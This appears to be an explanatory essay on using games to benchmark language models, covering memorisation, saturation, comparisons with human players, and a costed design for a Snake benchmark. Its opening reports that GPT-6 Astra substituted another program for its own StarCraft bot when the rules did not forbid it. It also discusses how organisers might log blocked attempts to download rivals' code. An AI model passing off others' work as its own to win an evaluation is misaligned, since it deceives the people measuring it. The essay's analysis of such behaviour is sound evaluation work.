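The StarCraft incident shows that GPT-6 Astra will sometimes substitute another program for its own when the rules don't mention substitution, but not how often, or whether Opus 5.5 would do the same after a similar run of defeats. A few runs without a violation are also weak evidence that a model follows the rules. If a model broke the rules in 5% of its runs, five runs would reveal at least one violation only 23% of the time. With no violations in five runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate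 still extends to 52%.

A ranking should make rule violations impossible, but a study of rule-breaking has to leave an opportunity open and count how many models take it. StarSkirmish has now cut off the internet, so models can no longer download Stardust, and the benchmark's scores can't show whether they would if they could. The organiser can still recover some of that information by logging blocked attempts to download a rival's code. A failed attempt leaves the model's score valid, and the organiser can report the number of attempts separately, along with the number of runs.

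## What games reveal that exams do not

Supporters of game benchmarks usually claim that models can't do well by repeating memorised answers, that the games stay hard because opponents keep improving, that they test abilities exams miss, and that they show how a model behaves as well as how it scores. There is some evidence for all four claims, but each needs qualifying.

### Can a model memorise a game?

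A model that has seen an exam question in its training data can repeat the answer. This rarely works in a game like *Tetris*, because within a few moves the board usually reaches a position that nobody has written about. *LMGAME-BENCH* (2025) tests models on six well-known games and treats overlap with training data as negligible for four of them, because they have so many possible positions. These four are *Tetris*, *Candy Crush*, the number puzzle *2048* and *Sokoban*, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets.

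But a model can also memorise strategies. Its training data may include the advice to keep the largest tile in a corner in *2048*, or to avoid holes in *Tetris*, and this advice works even in positions the model has never seen. Using it isn't cheating, since people learn games from books too, but it makes a good score in a famous game weak evidence that the model can work out a new one.

Games with a fixed script are much closer to exams. Fan transcripts of the courtroom game *Ace Attorney* are available online, and in *LMGAME-BENCH* the models whose output most resembled those transcripts also tended to play best. The researchers then masked the characters' names, paraphrased the text and made the models reason before answering. After these changes, the correlation disappeared and the ranking followed the quality of the models' reasoning. They also tested for memorization of *Super Mario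 Bros.* by asking models to put shuffled frames from the first level in order. A few models did this moderately well, but they weren't the ones that got furthest in the game.

Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, disguised the rules themselves. General Game Playing is a framework in which a program receives a game's rules as logical statements. In tic-tac-toe, for example, one rule is that a symbol fills a column if it is in all three of the column's rows. The researchers gave four models the rules of 35 games and a sequence of five moves, and asked for the resulting position. A simulator checked the answers. Because the models did not have to choose good moves, the test measures whether they can follow rules, which a player must do before strategy matters.

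The disguised versions kept the same logic but replaced names such as "cell" and "capture" with random strings, numbered placeholders or unrelated words such as "chair". The table shows how often each model got the whole position right.

| Model | Original names | Random strings | Numbered placeholders | Unrelated words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 64% | 58% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59% | 41% | 43% | 31% |
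| GPT-OSS 120B | 39% | 8% | 8% | 1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13% | 6% | 1% | 0.1% |

Świechowski and colleagues call the decline mild, which is reasonable for Gemini 2.5 Pro but not for GPT-OSS, which lost most of its correct answers. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro had trouble with some arcade games. With placeholders, its share of exact answers fell from 50% to 20% in a version of *Snake* and from 100% to 65% in a version of *Bomberman*.

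Memorised games probably don't explain the whole decline. Meaningful names also make it easier to keep track of which symbol is which, and unrelated words can mislead, which may be why they caused the largest decline. A trading game called *farmers* provides clearer evidence that models use prior knowledge. Its published rules leave out two constraints that a person would expect, and the Gemini models applied them anyway and got the position wrong. A model that fills in rules from experience will usually do better in familiar games and worse in games that only look familiar.

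Inventing new games avoids the problem more directly. *GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built around a language for describing simple video games, which researchers can use to generate new rules and levels. Its experiments use an existing suite of 118 games, many of them modelled on arcade games, although the paper's title refers to "infinite games".

Their results compare two sets of Sokoban levels, one generated by a program and the other taken from XSokoban, a long-established collection designed by people. Gemini 3 Flash won 68% of its attempts on the generated levels and 4% on the XSokoban levels, while o3-mini won 52% and none. This is the opposite of what might be expected if the models relied on memorised solutions, since the XSokoban levels are the established ones. Those levels need longer plans and leave less room for mistakes. Generating levels therefore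 protects against memorised solutions but can also make a test easier.

Organisers can also keep their games secret. *AI GAMESTORE* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) released only 10 of its 100 games, and TCG-Bench, a test built around a card game, uses private cards. But outsiders can't check secret games for bugs or unfair rules. The games also become less secret each time an organiser tests a model over the internet, because the model's provider receives the prompts.

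### Weak players also produce winners

*Agent Island*, a working paper in which models compete in a game of cooperation, conflict and persuasion, argues that a contest doesn't saturate because a new model can always outperform the current leader. This is true of the ranking, but one model will rank first even if none of them plays well.

Suppose two models play a duel that ends as soon as either makes a fatal mistake. In each round, A has a 10% chance of making one and B has a 20% chance. A wins if B makes a mistake and A doesn't, which happens in 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% of rounds. B wins in 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%. Leaving out ties, A wins 18/26, or 69%, of games, and the average game lasts fewer than four rounds.

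Now suppose both models become a hundred times more reliable, so their chances of a fatal mistake fall to 0.1% and 0.2%. A wins 67% of games that don't end in a tie, so the ratings barely change, but the average game lasts more than 300 rounds. A win rate alone can't distinguish these two pairs of models. The early deaths in SnakeBench suggest that many of its models were closer to the first pair.

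The same example shows how a simple game can still saturate. If the organiser stops each game after 100 rounds, the reliable pair gets through 74% of games without a fatal mistake. Most games then end in a tie or depend on a secondary score such as apples eaten, so the organiser needs a harder game to separate the models.

Comparing models with people, like comparing them with baseline bots, can show whether the top-ranked model plays well. Ying and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write simplified versions of 100 popular games from Apple's App Store and Steam, which human testers then corrected. Then 106 people played ten games each, for two minutes per game. Seven models played for the same game time, but the harness paused the game every second so that they could choose their moves for the next second.

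The best model scored 8.5% of the human median. That figure is a geometric mean in which the lowest possible score for a game is 1% of the median, so total failures pull it down sharply. The models made almost no progress in 30 to 40% of the games. A model that scores 1% in 35 of 100 games must average about 27% in the other 65 to reach 8.5% overall, since 27 to the power of 0.65 is about 8.5. The best model was therefore perhaps a quarter as good as a typical person at the games where it made progress.

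Slow reactions don't seem to explain the gap. The models did about as badly in puzzles and other games that need little coordination as in games that need more. They did worst in games that require memory, planning or working out how an unfamiliar world behaves. These models are about a year old, so the gap has probably narrowed.

The test left much room for improvement but was poor at ranking models. The differences among the top six of the seven were not statistically significant. Scores can end up close together when a test is too hard, just as they can when it is too easy.

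Averages can also hide areas where people are still ahead of models. In KradleBench, a game benchmark from November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra led overall, but a human expert led in combat.

### Are language models terrible at games?

Julian Togelius, a professor at New York University, thinks language models are much worse at games than their other abilities suggest. He updated an older game benchmark to test them, and NYU Tandon's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?* quotes his conclusion: "They absolutely suck. All of them." He was discussing the paradox that a model can write a playable game from a single prompt but can't play one.

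*GVGAI-LLM*, which Togelius co-authored, contains a lot of evidence for this view. GPT-4o mini won 10% of its attempts across the 118 games. None of nine models won *Boulder Dash*, in which the player digs through a cave while avoiding enemies and falling rocks, but a search program called olets won it 56% of the time. In lost games, models walked into walls for an average of 137 steps in a row, compared with 14 in games they won.

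Some results were better for the language models. Gemini 3 Flash won 96% of its attempts at a navigation game called *Escape*, compared with 68% for olets, and the two tied at 76% in *Zelda*. The comparison also favours olets, because it can simulate moves before choosing one, while the language models had to predict the consequences from a description of the rules. NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* points out that such simulators aren't available for most modern games. It also says that programs trained by trial and error can fail when only the colours on the screen change.

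The harness could have caused some of the wall-walking, because it gave the models no record of earlier moves, and a model with no record of hitting a wall may well try again. When Li and colleagues added a history, Llama 3.2 90B's win rate rose from 0% to 52% in *Aliens*, but o3-mini's fell from 52% to 16% in the generated Sokoban levels. None of the differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the effect of memory is unclear.

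Part of Togelius's verdict is now out of date. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 shows that a language model with a good harness can master unfamiliar turn-based games. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, October 2026) describes a run in which four agents defeated the Ender Dragon, the final opponent in the building and survival game *Minecraft*. They had to make tools, collect rare materials in a second dimension, find an underground stronghold and destroy the ten crystals that heal the dragon. They had no assigned roles, and the only game-specific code they were given was a standard library for controlling *Minecraft* characters.

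The run took 27 hours and 14 minutes, about half of it after the first agent had reached the dragon's dimension. The team died 605 times, about once every 11 minutes per agent, even on the Easy setting. Although a person who died that often would not seem very good at *Minecraft*, the agents lost only time and equipment when they died, and they kept to their goal for more than a day.

The agents did this by writing 2,783 programs that controlled their characters. The result fits the paradox fairly well, because they turned playing the game into a programming task. However, it comes from a single run in which Google DeepMind researchers tested a Google model. Togelius's verdict no longer holds for turn-based games or for long games that a model can play through code. It is still close to the truth for much direct play in real time, where even GPT-6 Astra fails most of the hardest tasks in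 Gym-Anything-RT unless the clock stops.

### Abilities that exams miss

*AI's Achilles Heel*, a Scientific American interview about ARC-AGI-3, argues for interactive tests on the grounds that most benchmarks are "stateless". The model gets a question and gives one answer, so the test can't show whether it explores, plans or learns how its surroundings work. This is a good reason to expect games to measure something extra, but it doesn't prove that a particular game does.

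A game shows little about any ability if the scores are close to chance. *LMGAME-BENCH* tested how much its harness helps with this problem by switching parts of it on and off. The perception module replaces or supplements the screenshot with text, such as the coordinates of every box and wall. The memory module supplies recent positions and moves, along with lessons from earlier mistakes. The share of runs that failed to beat a player moving at random was 40% without the harness and 13% with it.

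The table shows average scores with each module. Random play scores 0 in Sokoban and 100.4 in 2048.

| Model and game | No modules | Memory | Perception | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Sokoban | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| o4-mini, Sokoban | 1.3 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| GPT-4o, 2048 | 70.4 | 107.0 | 73.3 | 106.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, 2048 | 44.6 | 98.1 | 73.7 | 106.0 |

In Sokoban, nearly all of Gemini 2.5 Pro's improvement came from the text description of the board. The model could evidently plan much better than its original score suggested, but it couldn't read the board well enough from an image, so without the description the game largely tested its vision.

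The gains in 2048 are weaker evidence of skill, though they look just as impressive. GPT-4o's score rose by half, from well below the average for random play to six points above it, a margin smaller than random play's standard deviation of about eight points. OpenAI's stronger model o3 also wrote the lessons in the memory module, so some of GPT-4o's improvement may come from o3's understanding of the game.

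The researchers then compared eight models' game results with their scores on 20 established benchmarks. The models ranked in a similar order in *Sokoban* and on mathematics and coding tests. Their rankings in *Tetris* and *2048* were closer to those on puzzle tests, such as one based on the *New York Times* game *Connections*, and their ranking in *Ace Attorney* was closest to that on a language test.

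Eight models are too few to establish these patterns. With eight models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be significant at the 95% level, and even an observed correlation of 0.9 has a 95% interval from roughly 0.5 to 0.98. Comparing five games with 20 benchmarks gives 100 correlations, so about five would pass the significance test by chance if there were no real relationships. The models also ranged in ability from Llama 4 Maverick to o3, and when some models are better at nearly everything, most tests will rank them similarly.

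*LMGAME-BENCH* also says that mathematics and coding scores largely determine the rankings in Sokoban, *Tetris* and 2048. It bases this claim on a separate statistical model that predicts each game's ranking from five types of benchmark. For 2048, the predictions have a correlation of only 0.25 with the actual ranking, and coding has a weight of zero. The correlations for Sokoban (0.93) and *Tetris* (0.83) are much higher, but each fit estimates six numbers from eight language models. With so little data, an ordinary regression on five columns of random numbers would reach a correlation of about 0.8 on average.

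A training experiment in the same paper gives better evidence that games and exams measure different things. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on easy Sokoban puzzles and tested it on other tasks before and after.

| Task | Before | After Sokoban training |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, larger board | 5.9 | 9.0 |
| Rearranging blocks, two-dimensional version | 9.0 | 29.5 |
| Shopping on a simulated website | 7.0 | 19.1 |
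| School mathematics problems | 89.5 | 89.0 |
| Database queries | 25.0 | 17.5 |

After training on Sokoban, the model got better at tasks that take several steps but no better at mathematics or database queries. This suggests that Sokoban and mathematics test different abilities. The mathematics score had little room to rise, but the database score had plenty. The result comes from one small model, which may have partly learned how to behave in tasks with many turns rather than how to plan.

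Predictive validity, or how well a test score predicts performance at something else that matters, is more important for someone choosing a model. A game is useful if its scores improve predictions of, say, how well a model will run a warehouse, beyond what exam scores already predict. The correlations above don't show whether games do this, because they compare games with other benchmarks. Finding out would take results from many models on a game, an exam and the actual job.

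### Proving theorems and losing at StarCraft

In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a statement about the limits of computation that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). A month earlier, McPheeters had reported that the best model's *StarCraft* bots won only 7% of their games against the three best human-written bots.

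The *StarCraft* and mathematics results differ in how many attempts the models get, so they don't by themselves show that *StarCraft* requires something that mathematics doesn't. A researcher can run a proof search many times, throw away every failure and publish the one proof that a computer accepts, whereas every game counts towards the score in a game benchmark.

A system that finds a valid proof in 1% of attempts has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one in 500 attempts (1 − 0.99^500). If it also had a 1% chance of winning each game, it would come last in almost any tournament. The 1% figures are illustrative, since nobody has published comparable success rates for the two tasks.

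McPheeters acknowledges that the one-hour limit for writing a bot was also a factor, but the benchmark was considerably easier than a real bot tournament because it used three two-player maps.

The contrast shows that success in mathematics is a bad guide to how a model will do when it has little time, an opponent and no chance to discard failed attempts. Someone who needs a model for that kind of work should test it under those conditions. The contrast doesn't show that models lack a general ability to plan, and a poor game result is no reason to doubt a proof that a computer has checked.

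### The model that kept proposing alliances

In a 141-hour *Minecraft* test, GPT-6 Astra got further than any other AI system. According to Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*, it also spent hours growing potatoes after one of the game's monsters blew it up. A measure of progress leaves out this behavior, which would probably matter to someone who wants an agent to work unsupervised for days.

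*A Robot is Sprinting Towards You* (Liang, 2026) recorded a more striking difference in behaviour. Eleven models played 30 games of a battle royale, in which players fight with weapons and cars until one is left, and a shrinking safe zone forces them together. The models chose every move themselves. Between games, they could edit two files, one describing their character and one with notes on the game.

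| Model | Wins | Kills | Deaths outside the zone | Cost per win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 13 | 30 | 15 | $0.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5 | 22 | 8 | $26.78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 26 | 7 | $26.53 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 38 | 13 | $61.44 |

Grok won 43% of the games. Within a few matches, it learned to kill opponents by ramming them with a car, and it kept doing so. It called itself ZoneReaper and added its record of wins to its character description. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeatedly proposed alliances and told the others its location. In one game, it suggested teaming up four times in the first 50 turns and offered to help deal with a sniper, but nobody replied. In another, it was still unarmed after 12 turns and asked for spare equipment, but it eventually found a weapon and won.

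If all eleven players were equally good, each would win about 2.7 games on average. Grok won far more than luck would explain, and the 95% interval for its true win rate is roughly 25 to 63%. Sonnet had the second-most wins, with five, but an average player would win at least that many 13% of the time, so Sonnet is not clearly better than average.

Liang attributes Grok's success to the absence of an "alignment tax", the performance lost by training a model to be careful and helpful. Sonnet's alliances make this plausible, but the experiment can't establish it, because the eleven models differ in many ways besides how cooperative they are. Liang cites Sonnet's eight deaths outside the safe zone as one sign that it was reluctant to compete, but Grok died that way 15 times. Grok may instead have succeeded because it found a better tactic early and wrote it down. Giving Grok's notes to Sonnet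 and playing again would help separate these explanations.

Proposing an alliance can make sense even when only one player can win, because two players who leave each other alone early on both improve their chances against the other nine. Sonnet's proposals failed because nobody accepted them, and they might have worked with more cooperative opponents. The games show how Sonnet behaves among these particular rivals, which isn't quite the same as how good its strategy is.

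The ranking also depends on how the game is scored. Liang's points system rewards survival more than fighting. If only kills counted, GPT-5.4 would have come first with 38. Liang writes that Grok would have dropped to the middle of the table, but its 30 kills were the second-highest total.

Liang works for OpenRouter, which sells access to more than 600 models and helps customers compare them on price, so cost per win is a convenient measure for the company. The replays and the models' files are public, so readers can check Liang's account. Most of the models were mid-priced. Liang left out the most expensive ones, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, because they would have raised the cost of the 30 games to around $3,000. The results therefore don't show how the frontier models of the time would have behaved.

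As Liang suggests, a user might want Grok's behaviour in a tournament and Sonnet's in a household robot. But killing opponents in a game that rewards it is weak evidence that a model would hurt a person, and Sonnet's friendliness is equally weak evidence that it would be careful with a real robot. Friendliness isn't always useful either, since someone who uses a model to negotiate a price won't want it to reveal their position to the other side.

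Most users need a model that competes when the task calls for it and cooperates when it doesn't. Testing this takes more than one set of rules. In the same battle royale, half the games could reward the last survivor, and the other half could give every player a point for each player still alive at the end. A model that rammed cars only in the first kind of game, or proposed truces only in the second, would be responding to its goal.

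## Designing a new benchmark: a worked example with its cost

Suppose a small group wants to compare ten language models at two-player Snake. Whether slow answers should count depends on what the ranking is for, so the group runs the same games twice, once without a time limit, to compare reasoning, and once with a time limit, to choose a model for live control. It publishes both rankings instead of averaging them.

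### The specification

| Part | Choice |
|---|---|
| Board | 10 by 10, five apples, two snakes that start one square long |
| Moves | Both players choose up, down, left or right before either snake moves |
| Result | A snake that hits a wall or a body loses, and a head-on collision is a tie. If both survive 60 rounds, the one with more apples wins |
| Players | Ten models, a random player and a search program |
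| Schedule | 20 starting positions for each pair, with two games from each so that the players can swap sides |
| Clock | None in the first run, ten seconds a round in the second |

The prompt gives the whole scoring rule, including what happens after round 60, because a model that doesn't know the rule may pursue a different goal. Similarly, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues told models playing poker to maximise expected value, because a model could otherwise reasonably have played to protect its bankroll.

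The prompt also lists every earlier move by both snakes, so that a model can tell a timid opponent from a reckless one. SnakeBench left this history out. The harness does not list the safe moves. The models can't run code, because writing a program to play the game is a different test.

The random player picks each of the four directions equally often. The search program discards any move that hits a wall or a body, then any move into a pocket with fewer free squares than its snake's length, and then takes the shortest path to an apple. It does not predict the other snake's moves, so a model that loses to it would be a poor choice for live control.

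ARC Prize found in *Snakebench* that small changes in the input format could break a model's reasoning. The group designing the new benchmark should therefore finalize the prompt using practice positions and keep it unchanged once the scored games begin.

The time limit also needs a trial. If a model writes 100 tokens a second, a 3,000-token reply takes 30 seconds, and a snake whose model is always late goes straight ahead and hits a wall within ten rounds. The timed run therefore has to use a low reasoning effort, so a model's two scores differ both because it thinks less and because some of its answers are late. A third run, at low effort with no limit, would separate these two effects.

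### Illegal, late and refused moves

Steering into a wall is a legal but losing move in Snake. A reply is illegal only if the harness can't find exactly one direction in it, for instance because the model answered "diagonal" or never gave an answer.

The harshest rule makes any such reply an immediate loss. Suppose a model gives an illegal reply on 2% of moves, independently each time, and its games would otherwise last 60 moves. The chance of at least one illegal reply is

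1 − 0.98^60 = 0.70

so it loses about 70% of its games whatever its strategy. A rival with a 1% error rate would lose only 45% this way, and could finish higher with worse tactics. The table compares this rule with the alternatives. It assumes that going straight ahead is fatal in one position out of five.

| After an illegal reply | Chance that it costs the game | Games lost this way |
|---|---|---|
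| Immediate loss | 100% | 70% |
| Default action: the snake goes straight ahead | 20% | 21% |
| Random move that isn't immediately fatal | 0% | 0% |
| One retry, then a loss, if errors are independent | 2% | 2% |
| One retry, then a loss, if the model repeats 38% of its errors | 38% | 37% |

A nearly trapped model would do better to write nonsense than to guess a direction, because the harness would then pick a random safe move for it.

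The value of a retry depends on whether the model makes the same mistake again. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (Gumaan, 2026) tested eight small models on Sokoban, Connect Four and Othello. After a failed move, the harness added the move and an error message to the conversation and asked again. When the failed move had been the model's first choice, it remained so 38% of the time. When a different move had been the first choice, seeing the failure sometimes made the model choose the failed move. Telling the model not to repeat the move made no difference, but describing the failure without quoting the move removed most of the problem on average. The largest model had 1.7 billion parameters, so frontier models may well behave better.

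Error rates vary so much between models that the choice of rule can decide a ranking. In *LUDOBENCH* (2026), a test based on the board game Ludo, two models made illegal moves less than 1% of the time and Qwen-2.5-7B about 40% of the time. Errors also cluster in particular situations. Qwen-Plus averaged 4%, but failed 43% of the time when the dice roll would have taken a piece past the finish. If a Snake model's errors cluster in the same way, fewer of its games contain one, and the true figure under the harshest rule would be below 70%.

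In chess benchmarks, bad replies often end games. In *ChessArena* (2025), 31% of decisive games ended because a model couldn't give a legal move, and 25% ended in checkmate. *LLM CHESS* (2025) stopped a game after more than two failed replies, and 54 of 76 models had games that ended abnormally. Most of their errors were replies the software couldn't parse, rather than illegal moves.

For Snake, the best compromise is probably one retry followed by a default action. The retry message describes the error without quoting the reply. If the second reply also fails, the snake goes straight ahead, as it would in the arcade game if the player did nothing. Similarly, a model playing Werewolf in Game Arena forfeits its turn if it keeps giving unreadable replies, but a snake can't skip a turn, so it needs a default direction.

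In the timed run, a model gets a retry only if it has time left. When the ten seconds are up, the harness cancels the request, moves the snake straight ahead and sends the new board. The harness treats a refusal like an unreadable reply but counts it separately, because refusing to play is a different problem from failing to format an answer. A model that refuses every time needs no extra penalty, because its snake will soon hit a wall.

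Server failures, such as the request limits that interrupted Google's models in SnakeBench, need their own rule. In the unlimited run, the harness can wait and resend the request. In the timed run, a slow answer counts against the model, but if the provider returns an error, the group should replay the game.

### What it costs

Ten models form 45 pairs, and 40 games per pair make 1,800 games. If every game lasts the full 60 rounds and each model writes 3,000 tokens per move, the total is

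1,800 × 60 × 2 × 3,000 = 648 million tokens

or $6,480 at $10 per million. Nearly all of this pays for reasoning, since the answer itself is one word. Input costs much less. With 1,000 tokens per message, the 216,000 messages come to 216 million tokens, or $432 at $2 per million.

Each model plays 40 games against each rival, for a total of 360. The 95% margin of error is about 5 percentage points for its overall win rate and 15 points for its win rate against any one rival. These margins treat the games as independent, which makes them slightly too narrow when two games share a starting position.

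| Plan | Cost with input | Games per model | Margin on overall win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 games per pair, 3,000 tokens per move | $6,912 | 360 | ±5.2 points |
| Half the tokens | $3,672 | 360 | ±5.2 points |
| Half the games | $3,456 | 180 | ±7.3 points |
| Half of both | $1,836 | 180 | ±7.3 points |
| Twice the games | $13,824 | 720 | ±3.7 points |

Halving the tokens keeps the margin of error the same but changes what the benchmark measures, because the models think less and those that rely most on long reasoning may drop in the ranking. If the group wants shorter replies, it should lower the reasoning effort rather than cut replies off, since DeepSeek-R1 scored almost nothing in Real-Time Reasoning Gym when a token limit interrupted it. Halving the number of games instead would leave the test unchanged but make the result less certain.

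Each model also plays 40 games against each baseline program, which adds 800 games. Only the model's side costs money in these games, so they add $1,536, for a total of $8,448.

Ten dollars per million tokens is a mid-range price. The next table uses the standard prices in OpenAI's *Flagship models*, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and *Pricing*, and Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing*. It includes the games against the baselines and assumes every model outputs the same number of tokens.

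| Model | Input / output price per million tokens | Cost of each model's games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $3,379 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon, Gemini 4 Carbon | $4 / $20 | $1,690 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $3 / $15 | $1,267 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $845 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | $1.50 / $7.50 | $634 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $42 |

The ten models together cost about $15,460, nearly twice the first estimate, and the two most expensive account for 44% of the total. GPT-6 Luna adds almost nothing because OpenAI sells it for an eightieth of Astra's price. Prices also change quickly. For example, Argon and Carbon cost half as much until the end of November 2026.

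The timed run is cheaper because a model that writes 100 tokens a second can produce at most 1,000 tokens in ten seconds. At the same prices, the timed run would cost up to about $5,800, for a total of roughly $21,300 for the two runs. The third run, at low effort without a limit, should cost about as much as the timed one.

The group can save money on the unlimited run by playing all the games in parallel, one round at a time, and using discounts for slower answers. OpenAI takes 30% off background requests if the customer can wait up to two hours for an answer, and 40% off for up to eight hours. Sixty rounds would take at most 5 days with the smaller discount and 20 days with the larger one. Anthropic's batch service takes 50% off. Caching repeated input would save little, because input is only about 6% of the bill.

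In the timed run, all the models should use the standard tier. Otherwise, a developer could climb the ranking through a faster, more expensive tier without changing its model. Anthropic's fast mode runs Fable 5.2 up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price. OpenAI's Ultrafast tier costs three times the standard rate for GPT-6.2 Astra, rising to six times in March 2027.

These totals depend heavily on the guess of 3,000 tokens per move. Liang's battle royale cost $482 for 30 games with eleven models, or $1.46 per model per game. The Snake estimate is similar, at $1.92 with a price of $10 per million tokens, although the games are very different. A pilot with two games per pair would cost about $350 and measure how many tokens the models actually use per move.

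### What to publish

An outsider should be able to rerun the benchmark and recalculate the ranking, which requires the following:

- The harness code and every prompt, including the retry message and the code that looks for a direction in the reply.
- The exact version of each model, the dates of its games, its reasoning effort, its output limit and its service tier.
- The seeds, with the starting positions and the order in which apples appear.
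- A replay of every game that records each board, the raw reply, the move the harness made, the response time and the number of tokens.
- The full matrix of wins, ties and losses among all 12 players, separately for each run, with intervals.
- The number of illegal, late and refused replies and of server failures for each model.
- The median latency and the latency that a model exceeds on one move in 20, because a single very late answer can kill a snake.
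- The cost per game, with the date of the prices.

Game Arena already publishes much of this, and Kelly shows a Werewolf leaderboard with the average cost of a game next to each rating. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also counted retries in chess, which a win rate does not show. The best Gemini model needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 consistently needed more than five.

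Only the seeds need to stay secret until the games are over, so that nobody can prepare for particular positions. The group can publish a hash of the seed file beforehand to prove that it didn't pick favourable positions afterwards. Later editions need new seeds, because models may train on the published replays.

### Keeping the game hard

Once most games reach round 60 with both snakes alive, the ranking depends on how many apples each snake collects, and a snake can collect apples without reacting much to its rival.

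A larger board could make this worse. On a 20 by 20 board, the snakes have four times as much room and meet less often, so a match may turn into two single-player games side by side. Games also need more rounds, and raising the limit to 120 doubles the cost. ARC Prize suggested a larger board, walls and additional snakes. Walls are the safer choice because they force two snakes into the same corridors, whereas a third snake lets a weak player win by staying out of the way.

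Hidden rule changes test whether a model notices that the game differs from the one it knows. The group might tell the model that one rule has changed without saying which, and connect the edges of the board so that a snake leaving on the right comes back on the left. The model must be able to discover the change without dying. If apples in the corner are poisonous, the model learns this only by dying, and the lesson is useless unless the harness carries notes into the next game. The group should publish each hidden rule after use and invent another.

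Stronger baselines are the cheapest improvement. A search program that plans several moves ahead, including the opponent's replies, has no token fees, and the group can make it search deeper as the models improve. The group should keep the old baselines too, because companies retire their models and the baselines may be the only original players still available in five years. Including an open-weight model would help, since anyone can keep a copy.

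All of these changes except new baselines make ratings from different editions incomparable. Suppose one model finishes 100 points above the search program on the small board, and a newer model finishes 300 points above it on a large board with walls. The newer model may be better, or the search program may play worse on a board with walls. To find out, the group needs several players that have played both versions.

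The practical solution is to number the versions, never change an old one, and keep running new models on it as long as it still separates them. Adding one model to the original schedule, with 40 games against each of the ten earlier models and the two baselines, costs about $1,700 at $10 per million tokens. After an old version stops separating the best models, it can still show that a new model is worse at something its predecessors did easily.
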